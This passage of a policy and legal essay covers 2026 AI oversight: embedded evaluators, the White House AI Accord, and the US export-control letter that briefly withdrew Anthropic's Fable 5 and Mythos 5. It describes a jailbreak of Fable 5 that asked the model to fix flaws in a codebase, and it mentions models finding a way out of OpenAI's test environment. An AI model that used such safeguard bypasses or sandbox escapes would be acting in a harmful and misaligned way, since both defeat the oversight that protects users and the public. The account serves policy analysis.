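OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees with the critics about Altman's pledge but still welcomes the programme, because the assessors are credible and nobody was forcing OpenAI to let them in. That judgement seems right, since four months of access to training data and unreleased models is much less than Altman promised but far better than a few days with a finished product.

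### Who controls what the evaluators publish?

Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". But The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported that on 5 October, according to Reuters, Anthropic and OpenAI were still privately seeking strict control over publication. Three days later, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed. Anthropic said the description did not fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied that it wanted to approve the full text of reports.

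The companies reasonably worry about trade secrets, because an evaluator who visits several labs could carry ideas between them. But details of how a company trained a model can also be evidence of the model's risks.

METR got good terms at Anthropic, perhaps partly because few organisations can do the work and METR is the best known of them. Newer partners get less favourable terms. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in that tier, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, a subject much closer to the national security argument than most of the work at OpenAI. The public therefore has the weakest guarantee of candour on one of the highest-stakes subjects.

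Evaluators with a formal right to publish can still feel pressure over what they write, even without a request from the developer. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, went to OpenAI's offices to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. They had planned two days but needed six, spread over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. They praised the access they eventually got and stood by their findings, but said the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

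Money creates a similar problem. METR takes no funding from AI companies and relies on donors and public bodies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture, however, each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture to evaluate it, though Anthropic acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better. Accountants have long faced the same conflict, because the companies they audit pay their fees. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client, but the team doing the evaluation might not be.

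More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a public letter setting out minimum conditions for evaluators' work. They want evaluators to control their own findings, have broad access and be protected from retaliation. The companies could adopt all of these conditions immediately, but could also drop them later.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

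The most ambitious voluntary arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a one-page document that Trump and six executives signed on 29 September 2026. The executives were Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

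Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reproduces most of the text. It opens with the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", and then sets out "four layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and after deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking other systems.
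2. An internal team with the power to check that the controls work and that someone fixes any faults.
3. A partnership with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", which assesses the same controls from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company deals with the problems they find.

The design resembles the way large companies already manage financial risk. A competent team looking for ways out of OpenAI's test environment might have found the one the company's models used in the summer. But the four layers do not mention protecting weights from theft, vetting staff or deciding which foreign customers may use a model, which make up much of this dispute. They also do not require a company to publish what its auditor finds.

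The signatories agreed to meet regularly to work out standards, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common auditor or testing method. A company can therefore choose its own auditor and, within limits, how it is tested.

The Accord did not include the deadlines that now apply. Officials and the companies agreed on them at a meeting on 3 December, according to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim to have" a board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance, a softer promise than the others.

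Anthropic and OpenAI have a head start in hiring auditors, and OpenAI has said its embedded assessments support its commitments under the Accord. Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX had less than a month after the meeting to hire theirs. Few organisations can audit a frontier model, so some of these appointments may be hurried.

The Accord provides no penalty for missing a deadline. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the Accord is not legally enforceable. Trump called it "morally binding". A committee of each company's own board reviews its compliance.

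A company that broke its commitments under the Accord might still face action under other laws. If it falsely told customers or investors that an auditor had approved its controls, regulators could treat the statement as deceptive. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the Federal Trade Commission, the Securities and Exchange Commission and state attorneys general are all investigating alleged harms from AI more aggressively. But these laws punish false statements and provable harm, so a company that openly left the Accord would mostly face embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger.

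An angry president is a serious threat to a company, since he controls large contracts and can use export rules against it. That threat may well make the signatories comply, but their compliance then depends on the president's interest in the subject and his relations with each executive. This is a poor substitute for a rule that applies equally to everyone.

Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster", Common Dreams reported. The signatories themselves wrote, "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." President Biden also obtained voluntary safety commitments from AI companies in 2023. Three years later, the models are far more powerful, and the federal government still relies mainly on voluntary commitments.

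### Where promises run out

Voluntary arrangements achieved more in 2026 than their critics usually acknowledge. Companies held back two valuable models, disclosed embarrassing faults, and let outside experts see unreleased systems within weeks of deciding to do so. Any regulator would depend on the same technical staff and much of the same evidence.

But the companies could also set the terms. Altman promised employee-like access, but OpenAI delivered something narrower. The assessors' only real sanctions were to complain or to leave, and leaving would have deprived the public of the evaluation. An evaluator with a legal right of access would be in a much stronger position, because the company could not end the relationship by refusing to cooperate.

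The Accord also binds only those who signed it. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign, Hindustan Times reported. No Chinese developer signed either. The Accord therefore does not remove the fear of less cautious rivals that led Anthropic to drop its own pledge.

The companies cannot easily solve this by agreeing to slow down, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development, and that regular meetings under the Accord could raise similar concerns. A legal duty on every developer would remove much of the difficulty, because the companies would not need a private deal.

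However, compelling companies to act does little unless the requirements are specific. Charnock and colleagues point out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators without specifying what that means in practice. A company could therefore give evaluators very little access and argue that it was appropriate.

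## How has the US government restricted access to frontier models?

Before the Accord, Trump had already set up one voluntary scheme for AI companies. Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, lets developers have the government test their most capable models before release. Ten days later his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used a compulsory power in a letter to Anthropic, which then took two models off the market worldwide. Since then, developers thinking of declining the tests have had to consider that they might get a similar letter.

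### The executive order of 2 June

Trump had planned to sign a broader order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he did not like "certain aspects" of it. The delay reportedly followed calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

In the version he signed, Trump gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. After consulting the National Cyber Director and others, the director of the NSA decides how well a model must do on the test to count as a "covered frontier model". Officials may share their assessments with developers where they think it appropriate. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, points out that the secrecy gives the government some room to widen or narrow its review without telling or consulting the public.

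Officials had the same 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early. The 30 days run up to the release to those partners, though people often describe them as a period before public release, which may come much later. If the framework had existed in April, the government could have tested Mythos Preview before any of Anthropic's selected companies received it.

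Part of the order is meant to widen access. Trump told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. He also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for agencies and companies to coordinate their searches for software flaws and distribute the fixes.

The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limit applies only to that section, and a later clause preserves every power that agencies already have by law, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so Anthropic could not have relied on it to resist the letter that came ten days later.

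### Fable 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview

Journalists and officials often use "Mythos" for three different products, and even lawyers mix them up. Mondaq's *License To Model*, for example, gives April as the release date of Mythos 5. The differences matter because the June letter covered only two of the three.

| | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | April 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 9 June 2026 |
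| Underlying model | Earlier and slightly weaker | Same as Fable 5 | Same as Mythos 5 |
| Users at launch | Selected companies in Project Glasswing | A small number of trusted Glasswing partners | The general public |
| Protection against misuse for hacking | Mainly the choice of users | Mainly the choice of users | Filters that divert risky requests |
| Covered by the June letter | No | Yes | Yes |

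A jailbreak of Fable 5 was alarming because, in theory, it could give an ordinary customer the abilities that Anthropic reserved for Mythos 5's users. The main factual dispute in the episode is whether the jailbreak Amazon found came close to doing this.

### From launch to shutdown

Security officials already distrusted Anthropic when Fable 5 went on sale. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) traces this distrust to the growing list of organisations with access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic began with 12 partners and added about 40 more American software companies. It later sent the government a list of 111 trusted organisations, many overseas, which the administration approved. Then, according to The Washington Post, Anthropic told officials that it had added about 50 others.

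One of these was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. News reports suggested it was SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China. A source close to Anthropic says Anthropic quickly cut off a global telecoms firm when the government asked. But Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that the administration threatened Anthropic with export controls over the matter. The NSA was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 was released.

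Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. That week, Amazon's researchers tested Fable and found a way to get past its safeguards. Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, promptly told the company. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos because of the danger to banks. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about every company's frontier models, not just Anthropic's.

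Other companies were worried too, and at least five called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

On Friday 12 June the administration tried to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 voluntarily. A source at the company says the government called at 1 pm Eastern time and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 pm, almost three hours after that deadline. From then on, Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign national, anywhere, could use either model. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but gave no reason for the restriction, according to News Times (2026), which carried Bloomberg's account of the letter. He did cite laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence purposes.

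The restriction applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so by about 10 pm it had shut down both models for everyone.

The Commerce Department apparently intended the shutdown to include American users. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports a US official's account of a call that night, in which Amodei told Lutnick he now realised that the letter meant taking the models offline. Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If the official is right, Commerce used a rule about foreigners to recall a product from the whole market. An export control letter was a practical way to do this because it takes effect at once, whereas federal law gives officials no ordinary procedure for recalling an AI model. But the law may not permit such a use, and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Fortune that the letter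 was on "very shaky legal ground".

### A serious flaw or a trivial one?

Sacks gave the administration's version on X the next day. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports his claim that a trusted partner had found a way through the guardrails separating the consumer model from the hacking abilities of Mythos. He said officials asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks found it hard to see a jailbreak that let people operate a cyberweapon as anything but serious.

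The White House asked the NSA to check Amazon's findings, and the agency concluded that users could remove the guardrails, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* (2026).

Anthropic said on the night of the shutdown that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The technique was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, Fable found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which the company said other public models could find without a jailbreak.

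By the end of June, Anthropic had spent two weeks going through the evidence with Amazon and the government. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) disclosed that in one case Fable had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, which the company's first statement had not mentioned. But every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model from Moonshot, so an American export control on Fable could hardly keep that ability away from China.

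Two outside experts who saw the research broadly agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and received the report from Anthropic, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. TechSpot reported that Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, accepted some of the findings but thought Fable had shown nothing special enough to warrant such a drastic response. Other security experts wrote to the administration that leading models from other companies had the same weakness.

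The disagreement is partly about what safeguards are for. Anthropic made its filters broad to leave a margin around the dangerous requests. A request to find bugs in code may fall within this margin, while a request to chain several exploits into a working attack is far beyond it. Anthropic believes Amazon's researchers bypassed the filters only within this margin. An official who expects the filters to keep people away from a dangerous capability would consider the same event a breach.

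Anthropic has the better evidence about what Amazon's technique produced. It named the models that could do the same, and anyone with access to Amazon's report could repeat the comparison. But its tests don't show how Fable would have behaved if someone had used the technique on a harder target, or what the NSA did. If the agency found another way past the safeguards, or got more out of the model than Amazon had, the officials' alarm would make much more sense.

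Neither Amazon's report nor the NSA's test results have been released, so the public cannot settle this. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, also examined the safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and new versions were extraordinarily strong. That seems hard to reconcile with the NSA's reported conclusion, although safeguards can be very strong by the industry's standards and still fail against a skilled agency.

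### Did Anthropic refuse to act?

Officials complained about Anthropic's attitude almost as much as about the jailbreak. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that one of them blamed the company's "recklessness". Others told Politico that they had spent hours asking Anthropic to work with them and that the controls were a last resort. According to Fortune (2026), Bessent told Amodei during one call that he was making a bad decision.

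A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had not refused to resolve the issue. People at the company said that the warning came without notice and that the government gave no details of the threat. Lawfare says that when officials raised Amazon's concerns, Anthropic "blew them off".

Anthropic clearly declined to withdraw Fable voluntarily, since Lutnick would otherwise have had no need to send the letter. It is less clear that the company refused to repair anything. Nobody could have trained and tested a new filter in 90 minutes, so by the 1 pm call, an instruction to fix or remove the model was in practice an instruction to remove it. Anthropic could have taken Fable down for a weekend while its staff looked at the report, which would have been expensive and embarrassing, but less so than what followed.

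The two sides also disagree about the launch. Officials said Anthropic had failed to "honor" the executive order. But the order was voluntary and a week old when Fable came out, and the framework was not due until August. Anthropic says it told the government the release date several times and received explicit approval. According to Lawfare, however, an official told Axios that the administration had asked for a delay and Anthropic declined. Perhaps different agencies told the company different things. Without a formal process, no single official's approval would have settled the matter.

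### The Chinese access theory

The day after the letter, Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not mentioned Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak. The government did not publicly identify the group or explain how it got in.

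If the suspicion concerned the Korean telecoms company, the model involved was almost certainly Mythos Preview, because the row over that company began before Mythos 5 launched. The letter did not cover Mythos Preview, though an order designed mainly to stop such a leak presumably would have. The suspicion may therefore explain why officials were so quick to distrust Anthropic in June better than it explains the terms of the order.

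### The quarrel with the Pentagon

Some people suspected that the administration was retaliating against Anthropic. The company had been in a dispute with the Pentagon since US special forces used Claude in the January 2026 raid that captured Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela. After the raid, Anthropic asked for binding guarantees that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use it for any lawful purpose.

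When the talks failed in February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's software and called the company a "radical left, woke company". Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled it a "supply chain risk", a designation the government had never applied to an American business. Anthropic sued. In March, Judge Rita Lin blocked the ban and found signs of "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", meaning the government appeared to be punishing the company for its speech. In April, an appeals court in Washington sided with the military.

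By June, the US government had officially deemed Anthropic too dangerous for either the Pentagon or foreigners to use, as Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) observed. Sacks denied that the export controls were connected to the Pentagon dispute, and a White House official called the dispute completely unrelated.

The officials' own remarks did not help their case, because they had no bearing on whether Fable 5 was safe. One official told Axios, "They screwed us." A source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that the solution might simply be a change of attitude at Anthropic, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". Officials were also annoyed that the company had enlisted a security expert whom they considered a "radical Democrat".

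The fear about security was probably real, and revenge alone does not explain the events very well. Bessent had worked with Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, to repair relations with Anthropic in the spring. The warning came from one of Anthropic's largest investors, and several other companies called as well. The administration lifted the controls within three weeks. It also became involved in the release of OpenAI's next model, although Sam Altman was on good enough terms with Trump to sit beside him at the G7 summit that month. The earlier quarrel probably made officials less willing to believe Anthropic when it said the jailbreak was minor.

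### How the controls came off

Senior Anthropic engineers reached Washington on Sunday 14 June and began meetings at the Commerce Department the next day. By Tuesday the talks had stalled. According to a US official, Anthropic wanted to prove that it had already solved the problem, but CAISI and the NSA said its changes were not good enough and asked for more. As the discussions became more technical, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown took a larger part and went through the models' behaviour in detail with government specialists.

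On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Brown that Anthropic could supply Mythos 5 without a licence to the more than 100 organisations, all American, listed in an annex. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his statement that the department had evaluated "diversion risks", the export control term for the danger that an item reaches someone other than the approved recipient. Reddie (2026) noted that the exemption also covered foreign employees of the listed organisations and of Anthropic.

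Mythos 5 became available again before Fable 5, although it had fewer safeguards. This order was sensible because the government could judge each recipient of Mythos 5 individually, while Fable 5's safety depended on filters that officials were still testing. By then the restriction had little to do with nationality, since a foreign engineer at a listed company could use Mythos 5 but an American customer still could not use the safer Fable 5.

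Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to the approved American organisations and was still negotiating access for its foreign partners.

### What Anthropic agreed to

In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick gave Anthropic's commitments as the reason for lifting the controls. They included a promise to detect and address security problems proactively, according to DW, which cited a copy of the letter seen by Reuters. *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models* (Asokan, 2026) shows that Lutnick introduced the commitments with the words "among other things", so the letter may leave out some terms. Four days earlier, he had written that Anthropic would work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", without explaining what that meant for releases.

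Anthropic's own account is more specific. It made four commitments:

- It will give designated agencies early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and assign technical staff to help with the tests.
- It will quickly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share its new safeguards for testing, and join the clearinghouse that Trump ordered in June.
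- It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government testing.
- It will work with the government and other developers towards a shared, voluntary standard for the whole industry.

Some of this continued work that Anthropic had been doing for nearly two years. The company set no fixed length for the tests, did not promise to keep foreigners out, and did not publicly give the government a veto over releases. But Commerce gave up only this particular restriction and kept the power to send another letter, so the title of Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) describes the arrangement fairly.

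Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. In the rest, Fable may give information too vague to help an attacker. The filter also stops harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, so the settlement burdens legitimate programmers too. If Anthropic is right that the jailbreak exposed only routine defensive work, the filter adds very little safety.

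The most useful result may be a proposed scale for jailbreaks, which Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to obtain. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's discovery would score very low on what it adds to existing tools and low on the range of attacks it helps with. It might score higher on the other two, since it seems to have required little more than a simple request.

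A scale of this kind would have given the two sides in the June dispute something more definite to discuss than whether a jailbreak was "serious". It would not have ended the dispute by itself, because they disagreed about the facts that go into the scores. Anthropic says that governments have no agreed standard for when to act.

### From one company to the others

On the day of the shutdown, an administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not a national security threat because they did not surpass Mythos's level. The official said any model at that level or above would need to go through the administration first so that the government could strengthen its own defences. That requirement is hard to reconcile with an executive order that disclaims any preclearance requirement. "This is a de-facto licensing regime," another person told Axios, who expected companies to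 avoid antagonising the White House from then on.

OpenAI was the first test of that prediction. On 26 June, the same day that Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners approved by the government, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. A week later the wider release was still on hold, and OpenAI was in daily technical discussions with officials. OpenAI apparently limited the release without receiving an export control letter of its own.

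This kind of staggered release resembles what the June order envisaged, where officials and the developer choose the first users together. It also has a security benefit, because the first users can repair their systems before everyone else gets the model. But the framework was not yet due, and OpenAI made its choice two weeks after the government took a competitor's best product off the market. Mondaq describes the result as a voluntary framework backed by the threat of immediate export controls.

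The White House can still truthfully say that it does not license models, because the law lets developers release them without asking. But an informal system can be harder for a company to deal with than licensing, where applicants can usually find out the rules and when to expect an answer. OpenAI had no access to Anthropic's talks with the White House, so it could not easily learn which fixes officials had accepted. People familiar with those talks told Axios that the government needed a clear process for future models, with timelines and transparency standards.

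In December 2026, the government's tests were still voluntary and confidential, even with the Accord in place. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, the public had no reliable way to know whether officials had asked for changes, a delay or a different list of first customers.

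## Does export control law cover the use of a hosted model?

Developers who cooperate with the government's voluntary tests know that Commerce could send them a letter like the one it sent Anthropic. How much they need to fear this depends partly on whether Commerce had the legal power to send Anthropic's letter, and no court has ruled on that. Lawyers who have analysed the order tend to see a good case for controlling access to the weights, and a much weaker one for stopping foreigners from sending prompts to Fable 5.

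Lutnick required a licence before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). Deemed exports counted too. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the regulations that implement it, Anthropic needed a licence only if three conditions held:

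1. The models, or something they produce, are goods, software or technology that the regulations cover.
2. Giving a foreign person access to them is an export, a re-export (from one foreign country to another) or a transfer within a foreign country.
3. A valid rule or letter requires a licence for that transaction.

Lutnick cited two provisions as his authority for requiring a licence, and neither fits well.

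### The military-intelligence provision

BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* lets the bureau tell a company that "specific exports" need a licence because of an unacceptable risk that the items will reach military intelligence in countries including Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela.

The provision covers the intelligence arms of the armed services, such as Russia's GRU. It would not cover Midnight Blizzard, the group linked to the Russian campaign that used Claude, because Western governments attribute that group to Russia's civilian foreign intelligence service. A separate section of the regulations covers civilian spies.

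Lutnick wrote that officials feared military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave this fear some basis. But it found no precedent for requiring a licence for every foreign person in the world on such grounds.

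Commerce could argue that hostile users hide behind false identities, so any account might belong to the GRU. The argument has some merit, since the Russian and Chinese users whom Anthropic caught had evaded its regional restrictions. But if that possibility is enough to justify control, "specific exports" can mean all exports, and the list of countries has no effect. The provision is also harsh on legitimate users, because BIS reviews licence applications under it with a presumption of denial. A hospital in Lisbon that wanted Fable 5 back could have expected a refusal.

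Commerce normally aims "is informed" letters at much narrower targets. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the department has used them fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers, mostly in China, that might be involved in developing weapons of mass destruction.

### The emerging-technology provision

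The other provision, section 4817 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, requires the commerce secretary to control exports of emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It allows interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required". That wording helps Commerce because it shows that Congress expected the department to send letters of this kind. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the power before.

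But the power covers only technology that the government has already "identified" through a process involving Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other agencies. The process must include a public comment period. Nothing public shows that officials put Fable 5 or Mythos 5 through it.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026). He said "is informed" letters don't require the formal sign-off from State, Defense and Energy that licence applications do. That reasoning may hold for a letter under section 744.22, but it is weak for section 4817, because the interagency process there determines which technologies the secretary may control.

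Commerce might reply that an interim control would be useless in an emergency if it had to wait for the full process. A court might find that sensible, but to accept it, the court would have to read "identified" as "about to be identified".

Under the same section, officials must also consider how far foreign countries have developed the technology and whether controls would limit its spread. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, says a government could test whether a model adds to what adversaries can already get, or only whether it has a sensitive ability. He treats the choice as open, but for this provision Congress seems to have chosen something close to the first test. Anthropic's finding that a Chinese model could reproduce Amazon's demonstration would therefore be relevant in court.

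### Three users

Even a valid letter can only require a licence for something that counts as an export. BIS defines an export as sending an item out of the United States "in any manner", or releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. The rules apply quite differently to three kinds of user.

Suppose an Anthropic engineer in San Francisco, an Indian citizen on a work visa, moves a model's weights between machines as part of her job. She has received the file that makes the model work, though nothing has crossed a border. Rozenshtein considers weights the cleanest fit for export control, and according to the Harvard Law Review, access to them is probably a release of technology. If so, the law would treat Anthropic as having exported the weights to India.

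The deemed export rule may have a gap because it excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer executes and people cannot easily read. People cannot read a file of weights either, so a lawyer might argue that the exclusion covers it. The AI Diffusion Rule avoided this problem by placing closed-model weights in the "technology" part of the control list. Now that BIS has repealed that rule, the next company to receive a letter could make that argument.

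On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Mayer Brown notes that he did not mention an exemption for Fable 5. The two models have the same weights, so formally a foreign employee needed a licence to handle them as Fable 5 but not as Mythos 5. This inconsistency lasted until Lutnick lifted the remaining controls four days later.

If a French student in Los Angeles types a question to Fable 5 and the model is running in an American data centre, nothing leaves the country, so Commerce would have to show that Anthropic released technology or source code to him. He sees the answer but, as Harvard Law Review points out, never the weights, the architecture or the source code. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. If typing a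 prompt gives him only potential access, Commerce had no power to cut him off.

If a firm in Toronto uses the API to have Fable 5 summarise its contracts, each summary crosses the border from an American server to Canada. But a contract summary is not a controlled item, and the model's weights stay on the server. If the firm instead asked for a working attack tool and got one, Anthropic might well have exported the tool. The object-code exclusion would not cover this, since it applies only to releases inside the United States. Even then, only that answer would be an export, and the firm's next summary would still need no licence.

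### The case for calling it an export

The Toronto example points to Commerce's most promising argument, which Rozenshtein sets out. The regulations define technology broadly, as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Instructions for breaking into a particular system could meet that definition if the hacking software involved is controlled. The model's answer always reaches the user, so Commerce could easily prove a release.

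But Lutnick restricted the models, not particular answers, and according to Mayer Brown he did not identify the controlled items for which the models supply the necessary information. He also blocked every answer to stop a few dangerous ones. Rozenshtein says Commerce would have to defend that as a precaution, arguing that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop the dangerous answers. The legal question would then depend on the disputed jailbreak.

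(The definition of technology in the regulations does include the word "models". Mayer Brown traces it to 1996 or earlier, so it can hardly refer to Claude.)

Commerce could also argue that letting foreigners query a model releases the technology, because distillation can slowly transfer the model through use. Harvard Law Review compares this with object code, which the regulations exclude from deemed exports even though a skilled programmer can, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make chat access a controlled release.

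The comparison works well for an ordinary customer, whose few thousand questions would not be enough to build a rival model. It works less well for a campaign as large as the one Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, because copying on that scale does extract the model's abilities. A licence rule limited to that kind of copying would be easier to defend than the June order. But the copy would be a different model with different weights, so Commerce would still have to explain what technology the copier had received.

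In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (2026), export lawyer Dilyn Loveless puts the government's case more broadly. Loveless explains that controls have always covered intangible technology and software, so on this reading the careful course is to stop the deemed export first and settle the technical questions afterwards. That is a reasonable way to handle an emergency, but it assumes that a deemed export is taking place.

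### The cloud precedent

In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June, BIS has generally told companies that providing cloud services is not an export. According to The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS has historically not treated it as an export when a company lets foreigners use software hosted on an American server, provided they cannot download it and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology. Fable 5 closely fits this description.

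An agency can change its interpretation, but cloud companies have built their compliance systems on this one for nearly twenty years, and a private letter to a single developer is an odd way to reverse it. If remote use is a release, Commerce could also control foreign customers' use of many other American online products, including the security tools that companies use to find flaws in their own software.

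BIS moved away from its old position in November, but only for chips. Its new rule applies to chips that have physically left the United States, and BIS treats a switch to a prohibited use as a transfer within the foreign country. Commerce can therefore cite hardware that crossed a border, which it cannot do when Fable 5 runs in Virginia. The rule may still affect some hosted models. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) reports that the rule requires a licence when someone uses remote computing power above its threshold to train or supply models for companies from China and other listed countries. Even for chips, WilmerHale doubts that BIS has clear authority for everything in the rule.

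Anthropic could also have argued that Fable 5 was published software, which the regulations exempt. Harvard Law Review considers this argument plausible because anyone could sign up for the model. However, Anthropic sold access to the software without giving anyone a copy. Commerce would have trouble raising this objection, because if customers did not receive the software, it is hard to say what Anthropic exported. If using the model does count as receiving the software, Anthropic had arguably published it. The argument would not help with Mythos 5, which was never on general sale.

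### Other legal routes

Commerce could have put the models on its public control list. Mayer Brown suggests using 0Y521, a temporary category for items without their own entry. BIS would publish the technical features that concern it, so every developer could check whether its model had them. This would have been fairer than a letter to one company, but a listing alone would not make remote use an export.

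The president could also try to restrict access under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most American sanctions. It covers many dealings with foreigners besides exports, and the Treasury has used it to restrict some cloud services to Russia. But the Berman Amendment to the act exempts "informational materials", which arguably include a model's written answers.

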